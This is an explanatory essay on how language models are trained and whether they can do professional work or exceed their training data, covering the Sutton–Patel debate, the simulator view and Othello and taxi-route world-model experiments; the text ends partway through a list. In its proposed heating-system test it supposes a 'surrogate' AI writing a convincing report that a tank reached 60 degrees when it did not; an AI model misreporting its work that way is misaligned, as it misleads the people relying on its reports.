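# Can AI systems match human professionals, and can their output exceed the data and compute used to train them?

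## What a language model is trained to do, and the two questions

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts text that people have written. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. These systems write software, answer graduate-level science questions and take on paid office work. People who study them disagree about whether they can do a trained professional's work, and whether they can produce anything that their training did not, in some sense, already contain.

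### Predicting the next token

Text enters a model as tokens, pieces that are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives *re*, *run*, *happi*, *the* and the comma as typical examples, and puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

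Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large text corpus. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports using 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two new models. The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log p(next token given the preceding tokens)

The text *The cat sat* has three tokens. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a marker opens the document, so that the model has something to predict the first token from. Suppose the model gives *The* a probability of 1/8 after the marker, *cat* 1/16 after *The*, and *sat* 1/4 after *The cat*. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties are 3, 4 and 2, so the loss, which is their average, is 3. A model that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step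 would have the same loss. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If only the probability of *sat* changes, from 1/4 to 1/2, its penalty drops from 2 to 1 and the loss drops to about 2.67. The penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so it is very large when a model almost rules out something that people do write.

The formula contains no term for truth, quality or purpose. A misprint in the corpus counts as the right answer at its position, just as the decisive step of a proof does. People disagree about whether a model that succeeds at this task also gains the abilities people used to write the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, for example, argues that the training objective tells us little about how the trained system works inside.

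To generate text, a program usually draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to predict the next one. A setting called sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Higher values make it more random, and lower values favor the most likely token more strongly. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2.

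### From a predictor to an agent

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given an exam question, it may well continue with another question, because questions often follow one another in exam papers. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. The score can come from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a unit test or a proof checker.

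DeepSeek used both methods to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions. After such a process, a good part of the model's training data is output from other models or from the model itself, rather than text written by people.

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, calls this software scaffolding. The software gives the model a goal, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or a program to run. The software executes the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop may run for hundreds of steps. Memory, often just a file of notes, carries information between stretches of work. An agent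 can therefore use facts that aren't stored in the model's weights, and a test of an agent measures the model and scaffolding together.

### Familiar cases, new cases and leaked ones

Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. A model trained on sums of three-digit numbers generalises if it can add a new pair of three-digit numbers. Sums of twelve-digit numbers are a harder test because they are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in kind, not only in detail, from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the contrast using two probability distributions. If training cases and later cases both come from a distribution P, classical theory can bound how much worse the model will do on the later ones. If the later cases come from another distribution, Q, the difference in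 performance includes an extra term that the classical bounds do not control. The book's examples include a medical model used at a different hospital and a language model applied to new laws.

It is often hard to say what P covers for a language model. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each stage of training has its own distribution. A coding request in an odd format may fall within the pretraining distribution but outside the fine-tuning distribution. If the model fails on such a request, the cause is more likely to be trouble following instructions than a lack of coding knowledge. Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders have to guess what counts as new.

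The opposite problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which inflates scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes. A web crawl may pick up the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. A fine-tuning set may contain close imitations of the questions, and developers occasionally include the test on purpose. Contamination is common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large web corpus and flagged as contaminated 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

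How much this matters depends on what there is to memorise. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on corpora containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies made little difference to scores, but around a hundred raised them to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero.

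Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got a different result. He invented programming tasks with four possible answers, where the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. He then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points over the 25% that guessing gives, and the gain remained when the tasks were reworded. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had to reproduce a whole worked solution, while Singh's needed only a single association. So a sharp drop in score after rewording is good evidence of memorisation, but a stable score does not prove that the test was absent from the training data.

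### One attempt or many

Because models draw tokens at random, the same model can fail a problem on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard. The paper tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 problems. It shows three of them, which one version of Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. By the formula, in a hundred attempts that version would almost certainly solve the second problem at least once, and would have a 39% chance of solving the third.

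The formula holds for one problem at a time. Codex-S, a version with extra training, solved 37.7% of the whole set with one attempt per problem and 77.5% within a hundred. Putting 0.377 into the formula gives almost 100% for a hundred attempts, which is too high because the average hides the problems on which p is close to zero. To avoid a similar error from using an estimated p, Chen and colleagues drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of k from the n would include at least one correct sample. The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one of the smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts give more chances of finding a solution that works.

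A user can achieve the pass@k rate only with a way to pick out the correct attempt. Codex-S reached its 77.5% with unit tests to select the attempt, but 44.5% when Chen and colleagues took the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

A user who needs every answer to be right cares about the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if the attempts are independent. At p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@k is 0.9999 but p^k is only 0.66. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions, many of them about pictures. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all sixteen answers had to be correct, across four tries at each of four versions of a question, the average was 85.8%. If errors were independent and occurred at a 3% rate, the average would have been about 61%, so the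 errors must cluster on particular questions.

### Doing a professional's work

Whether an AI system can do a professional's work to a professional's standard depends on the scope of the work. It may be a single deliverable, such as a legal memo or a budget spreadsheet, made from a brief that sets out what the client wants. It may be a whole project, which requires working out what the client needs, keeping many files consistent with one another and delivering something worth paying for. Or it may be a job, which requires doing such work reliably for months while the assignments change and nobody checks every item.

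A system that succeeds at single deliverables won't necessarily succeed at whole projects. If it gets 95% of individual pieces right and a project needs twenty of them, the whole project will come out right about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody fixes them. The actual rate can be higher because a careful worker catches mistakes, or lower because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

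A job requires reliability as well as good deliverables. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from average accuracy and divides it into parts. Consistency means getting the same result on a repeated task, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means that the system's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it hands over what it cannot do. Of two assistants who are each wrong one time in twenty, an employer would much prefer the one who flags the errors. Doing a job well also doesn't guarantee winning on a single deliverable, since a dependable employee may still lose a side-by-side comparison with a specialist who has twenty years' experience.

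### Exceeding the training

Can a model's output exceed the data and computation that went into it? People mean at least three different things by this.

People who say a model's output exceeds its training data may mean that the output is better than the work of any author in the data. This compares the model with individual people, so they need to specify the task. A model could beat every individual author on a quiz covering both contract law and organic chemistry just by learning from the writings of lawyers and chemists, even if everything it wrote was already somewhere in the data.

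They may mean that the output contains knowledge that is not in the data. If nobody has ever added two particular forty-digit numbers, their sum is not in any document, but it follows from rules that appear in thousands of documents. Whether that sum counts as new information is partly a question for information theory, which sets a formal limit on what computation can add. A fact about the world that arose after the corpus was collected is a clearer case. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting the weights cannot supply such a fact unless the data used for the adjustment contains it, whereas an agent can look it up.

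Or they may mean literally that the output needs more computation than training supplied, which is a very high bar. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, and running the trained model takes about 2N per token, according to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. A model would therefore have to process about 3D tokens to use as much computation as its pretraining did. For a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, that is about 100 trillion tokens, so a 10,000-token answer uses around one ten-billionth of the pretraining computation.

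Looser versions of this idea compare something other than total computation. One counts the steps that must happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers, which processes a training text of 32,768 tokens in 96 successive steps because it handles all positions at once. Writing a text of that length one token at a time takes 3,145,728 successive steps. Another version is based on how much extra training the same result would have required. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a developer can get the same result with a tenth of the training computation by using about 25 times as much answer-time compute, the computation used while a trained model works on a task. The returns diminish, and past some point additional answer-time compute stops helping.

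The answer can be yes on one of these readings and no on the others. The quiz champion outdoes every author with no new knowledge and very little computation. An agent that looks up this morning's exchange rate reports something absent from its training data, but any clerk could do this as well and with as little effort. A system that spends a vast amount of computation recalculating a table of logarithms produces a table that was already in the corpus.

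The question about professional work is separate from all three. Most of an accountant's or a paralegal's everyday work applies known methods to a client's particulars, so a system could meet that standard without surpassing anyone. A system could also find a proof that no mathematician had found and still fail at routine professional tasks, such as sending a client the right version of a spreadsheet.

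## Does predicting human text produce an agent or a surrogate?

A model that predicts text well could be a surrogate of human text or a competent agent. A surrogate reproduces what a person would plausibly write, without the ability that produced the writing. A competent agent reliably reaches the goal of a task, even when the task differs from what it has seen. Running a surrogate in a loop with a web browser does not make it competent. The two may get the same marks on familiar exam questions.

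### The octopus and the parrot

The most careful argument for the surrogate view comes from two linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand e is to recover i. Their argument goes like this:

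1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the connection.
4. So a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn meaning.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

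The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what *coconut* or *rope* refers to, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. She begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

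Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave it the words *Three plus five equals*, and none of its five continuations gave eight. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year as their paper, soon proved that prediction wrong. It had learned only by predicting text, and it could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples.

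The argument's weak point is its third premise. The octopus overhears two people chatting, but a pretraining corpus also includes engineering manuals. A reader who had never touched a rope could learn from them that ropes stretch, hold knots and snap under too much load, and could probably design a passable catapult. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But it would need to memorise them only if it could not generalise, and whether it can is the point in dispute.

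The second premise is also doubtful. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, and argue that it could not execute a program because it has never seen one run. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that such tests could provide part of the missing connection between code and what it does, if the developer equipped the learner to recognise them. Ordinary text contains plenty of similar material, such as worked sums and bug reports. Bender and Koller's conclusion also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text, which excludes most current products.

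In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that people who read fluent text automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, whether or not there is one. The impression that a model's output makes sense is therefore poor evidence that the model understands anything. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic (random) parrot.

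They had some experimental support. In one study that Bender and Koller also cite, Google's BERT model did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then added negated versions of the items, so that certain telltale words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. This result is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it does not show that every high score has the same cause. Similarly, the fact that readers are easily fooled does not show that they are wrong about a particular model.

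Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that the parrot description confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system thinks. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Someone who learned arithmetic that way still adds by carrying digits, and he argues that the same is true of a model trained to predict the next token.

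His example is Claude deciding where to break a line of text, a task that is itself next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks the number of characters in the line as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and compares this with other quantities by rotating such curves. "Haphazard stitching" is a bad description of that. But a mechanism for counting characters is little evidence about how models handle coconuts or clients, and Alexander's analogy removes a reason for thinking models must be shallow without showing that they are deep. Experiments on the board game Othello and on planetary orbits test for deeper structure directly.

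### Sutton's case, and Patel's reply

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, so he has no objection to learning machines as such. He thinks language models learn from the wrong thing. He set out the case in 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*:

1. A model of the world predicts what will happen, including what will happen if you act.
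2. A language model learns to predict what a person would say.
3. What a person would say is not what the world does in response to an action.
4. So a language model has no model of the world. It mimics people, who do have one.

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He does not count predicting a token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no reply is right or wrong, so there is no truth for the model's supposed knowledge to be about.

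Patel objected that a model does make predictions when it predicts the next token, and that training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the token is the model's own action, not the world's response. The model does not change when a user replies unexpectedly. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will often abandon a bad approach and start again. Sutton did not accept this as the kind of surprise he meant, because it makes no lasting change to the model.

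His third premise is true of conversation but much less true of text in general. A corpus includes laboratory results, match reports, and records of commands followed by what the computer did. Predicting the computer's output from the command is predicting the consequence of an action. During pretraining, the model cannot choose the command, so it cannot test its own guesses. This limits the model, but less than having no information about consequences would.

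Patel also brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said that mathematics was different because its results follow from known rules, whereas people have to learn about the physical world by experience. A system could therefore prove hard theorems without contradicting his position.

They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that nobody shows an infant which muscles to move, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Even if it is a small addition, imitation makes up much of a paralegal's training.

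After the interview Patel wrote a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He grants that pretraining teaches a model what people would say, but thinks this obviously helps it learn afterward from real results. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model sometimes does. Suppose the correct answer is one particular string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model choosing at random would find it about once in 10^47 attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward. A pretrained model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts earns rewards that training can build on. Developers have used pretraining followed by reinforcement learning to produce models that write whole working applications.

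Patel also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning differ less than Sutton claims. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true token. This blurs an important difference, since pretraining rewards the model even for matching an author's mistake, while a verifier rewards what works. But his practical point about getting started is enough to support his case without the comparison.

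Sutton and Patel can both cite the game of Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and still became superhuman, while AlphaZero used no human games and was better. Sutton sees this as an example of the pattern he described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which methods that rely on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that scale with computation. Patel expects that to happen eventually with language models too. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels.

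Patel also concedes that models need the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, that they do not learn on the job, and that reinforcement learning on final outcomes provides little information. An episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens and yield roughly one bit, success or failure.

### What Sutton added in 2026

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports on a talk he gave in Shanghai the same month. Sutton said that a world model should be able to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", and that simulating low-level physics was far too narrow an aim. He thought human-level general AI might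 take another five, ten or even twenty years.

A longer conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, suggests that Sutton's view is less uncompromising than that sounds, and closer to Patel's than it seemed. Sutton called language models an amazing breakthrough that covered perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and said that prior knowledge and new learning should complement each other. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, but both he and Sutton objected that the learning then stops.

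They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. No training can therefore prepare an agent for the particular place where it ends up working, including the people there and their habits. When an interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that assistants now keep memories of their users, Sutton replied that the assistants' weights never change. The interviewers mentioned Cursor, a programming tool whose autocomplete model does get new weights from use. Javed accepted the example but noted that Cursor pools data from many users, so no user can teach their own copy something specific.

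The remaining dispute is partly about engineering. Updating a network on one new example at a time tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Patel would not be surprised if fairly simple additions to existing models got around it. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, using algorithms that also learn how fast each weight should change. Agents can already retain some lessons by keeping a file of notes. An employer would care more about whether the next assignment goes better than about whether a lesson is stored in the weights or in a file.

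### A target above human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went after a different assumption in 2023: that a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. His argument comes down to this:

1. Training scores a model on the text that actually came next, and better predictions always score better.
2. Some text is harder to predict than to write.
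3. So the score goes on favoring improvement after the model has matched the writers.

Suppose someone picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them and posts the line *8633 = 89 × 97*. The writer needed one multiplication, but a predictor given only *8633 =* must find the factors, which is harder. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over them has a penalty of log₂ 21, or about 4.4, on the first factor (counting it as one token). A predictor that can factor, and has learned that the smaller prime comes first, has a penalty of zero. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still quick, but factoring is so hard that widely used encryption depends on it.

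Hashes are another case where predicting text can be harder than producing it. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length and, if well designed, is easy to run forward but practically impossible to reverse. When a web page lists the hash before the original text, the author only had to run the function forward, but the predictor has to reverse it to predict the text. If the text comes first, the predictor only has to compute the hash, as the author did.

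More ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records experimental outcomes that the scientists may not have foreseen. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's errors on stage without being equally error-prone herself.

The training objective has no ceiling at human ability, but training may still fall far short of the best possible score. One critic, who accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion, objected that you can infer very little about what a system will learn from what its loss function would reward. On the predictive theory of the brain, people also try to predict what they will see and hear, and a perfect score would require foreseeing the lottery numbers, which nobody learns to do. The critic argued that both tasks have unlimited difficulty,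 so comparing people with models requires looking at how each works and what limits it. Yudkowsky, who had written that the model's task is harder than being a human, answered that he had meant only to rebut the supposed ceiling, and agreed that a broader comparison of the two tasks would be false.

Other readers doubted that training would teach a model to handle such hard cases. One reported that GPT, when asked for a hash, produced nonsense with the right length and the right characters. The arithmetic supports their doubt. If one token in a billion is a prime factor like the one above, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 4.4 billionths of a bit. A model with a limited number of weights would lower its loss far more by using them for grammar, geography and ordinary sums.

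Another objection, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that mistakes compound in long outputs because a model continues from its own earlier tokens, including the wrong ones. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the rest, a text of 10,000 tokens will almost always be ruined. A reader gave the example of a model that is analysing a chess game, writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and continues as if it had. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected, which was largely true of many models in 2023. Present-day agents run their code, read the error message and try again, and reinforcement learning has strengthened this behaviour.

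### One model, many characters

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't necessarily do good work when asked, because the most likely continuation of a bad essay is more bad writing. In 2022 a writer using the pseudonym janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator rather than an agent or a parrot.

The trained model is like the laws of physics, which determine how a storm develops but are not a storm and have no goals. The model is a rule for how texts develop, and running it produces characters, which janus calls simulacra. A character may have goals and pursue them well, or it may be a fool. The same model can produce George Washington, Darth Vader or a tired student guessing at an exam.

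This explains some odd behavior of early models. One user asked a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The first prompt resembled the start of a text in which someone answers badly. On this view, the later training that produced ChatGPT kept the simulator but made one character, a polite, helpful and honest assistant, appear nearly every time.

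If janus is right, the question "agent or surrogate?" applies to the character and the task rather than the model. Calling something a simulation also doesn't settle whether its work is real. A simulated bookkeeper can produce a correct total, even though a simulated surgeon can't heal a patient.

But a model asked to write like a genius can produce only what it can work out about how a genius would write. Yudkowsky also objects that the word *simulator* hides how hard the task is, since working out exactly who is writing can take more intelligence than being that person. And janus was describing models that had learned mostly by predicting text, whereas RLVR rewards an answer for passing a check, whether or not any person would have written it. The more of this training a model gets, the less it resembles a neutral rule for continuing human documents.

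### An observation that would separate the views

Both views predict good results on work that resembles the training text, but they predict different results when what a person would most likely write is the wrong thing to do.

An experimenter could test whether an AI is an agent or a surrogate by giving it a heating system with a clear manual, after changing one of the system's rules at random. For example, turning up valve B might now cool the tank instead of heating it. The AI has to bring the tank to 60 degrees and can discover the change only by trying the controls. A competent agent would notice the temperature falling, work out the new rule and reach the target. A surrogate would keep following the manual, or write a convincing report that the tank had reached 60 degrees. The experimenter would repeat the test with many random changes, and with human operators for comparison because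 people also trust manuals.

Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail any sufficiently sensitive test. A success would count against them only if the model had learned purely by predicting text, because a finished product's success might come from its later training. To test Patel's reply, a developer could run the same reinforcement learning from a pretrained model and from random weights, then compare the results.

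We can test Sutton's objection by sending the agent back to the same heating system after a week of other jobs, once with its notes and once without them. If it has to rediscover valve B even with its notes, Sutton is right about the part of the job that matters most to an employer. If it goes straight to the right setting with the notes but fails without them, he is right that its weights did not retain what it learned, but the agent can still heat the client's tank by using its notes.

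## Othello and planetary orbits: does a model learn the rules behind its data?

In the heating-system test, an experimenter changes a rule and watches what the AI does. Researchers have run similar experiments on small models trained from scratch on records of one board game, one city or simulated planets. The researchers know every rule behind the data, so they can check whether a model has learned them. The results bear on Sutton's claim that a system trained by prediction has no model of the world.

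### A board inside a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. To tell whether a move is legal, you need to know the color of each disc on the board, which a list of moves does not record.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The network, called Othello-GPT, received no rules and no description of the board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team removed every game that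 opened with the move C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and trained the network again. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

The team then tested whether the network's internal state contained information about the board. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The team trained probes, which are small separate models, to predict from these activations whether a square is empty, black or white. If a probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain that information. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probes were not working out the board by themselves.

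Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three members of the Othello team, later proposed criteria for such findings in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. One is that a "world model" should not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Knowing which squares are full would fail this test, because the list of moves already gives them. The colors of the discs can't be read directly from that list, since the network has to work out every capture to know them.

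A network might also contain information that it never uses, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations. They took a position in which, say, square E6 was white, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the square as black. If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It did so with an average of 0.12 moves per position wrongly included or left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that could never arise in legal play.

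These probes were nonlinear, so they could combine activations in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its color. A linear probe for ownership was right on up to 99.6% of squares. Converting ownership to color requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two. Editing also became simpler, because adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner.

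Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where the full board became readable. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal by then, so a shortcut may be enough to find legal moves without the full board. The network seems to use both an internal representation of the board and some shortcuts.

The basic result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

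### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model represents the board internally. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

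They tested this concern on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by compass directions for every turn. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three did well by the usual standards. The first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal.

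Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of rides that had reached the same intersection by different routes and were heading for the same destination, so the same continuations were legal after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 for treating such rides alike, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The team also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors did not explain the model's map.

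Finally, the team forced detours. At each turn, they had a set probability of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

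The same pattern appeared in Othello, where the network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The random training sets were much larger, which may explain some of the difference. But the second taxi model trained on over ten times as many rides as the first and was no better at recognising that two rides had reached the same place. A more likely explanation is that people who always take the best route leave no record of how to recover from a wrong turn. If so, a model that learned office work only from finished, correct documents might have a similar weakness.

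### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection on this map, the model chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of test scenes, compared with none without the edit.

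Beckmann and colleagues traced the impossible city implied by the model's routes to the model losing track of the taxi's location. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in far fewer dimensions. Normally the pattern for the current intersection is strong enough to override the others. It weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that makes up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. The pattern for a wrong intersection then overrides it, and the model predicts a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location.

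When the team kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. Poor localisation therefore explains some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The reply's defence doesn't extend to the shortest-route model. Only 13% of its intersections could pass the same 90% test, and it never coped with the detours.

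Changing the training can also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues train a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This pushes the model to keep a compact summary of the current state instead of repeatedly looking back through the whole sequence. When Beckmann compared two equally large random-walk models, a probe could recover 95% of street connections from the model trained with the extra task, compared with 82% from the one trained without it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once also makes routes more consistent and more robust to detours.

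### Planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples and tides, which the ellipses don't describe.

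In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's laws, which explain them. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on sequences of coordinates from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

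To find out what the model had learned, the team invented the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. The probe works like this:

1. Choose the rules to test for, and list the quantities they depend on, called the state. For orbits, these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, label the examples with a different weighted sum of the state.
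3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Run all the copies on the same new orbits.
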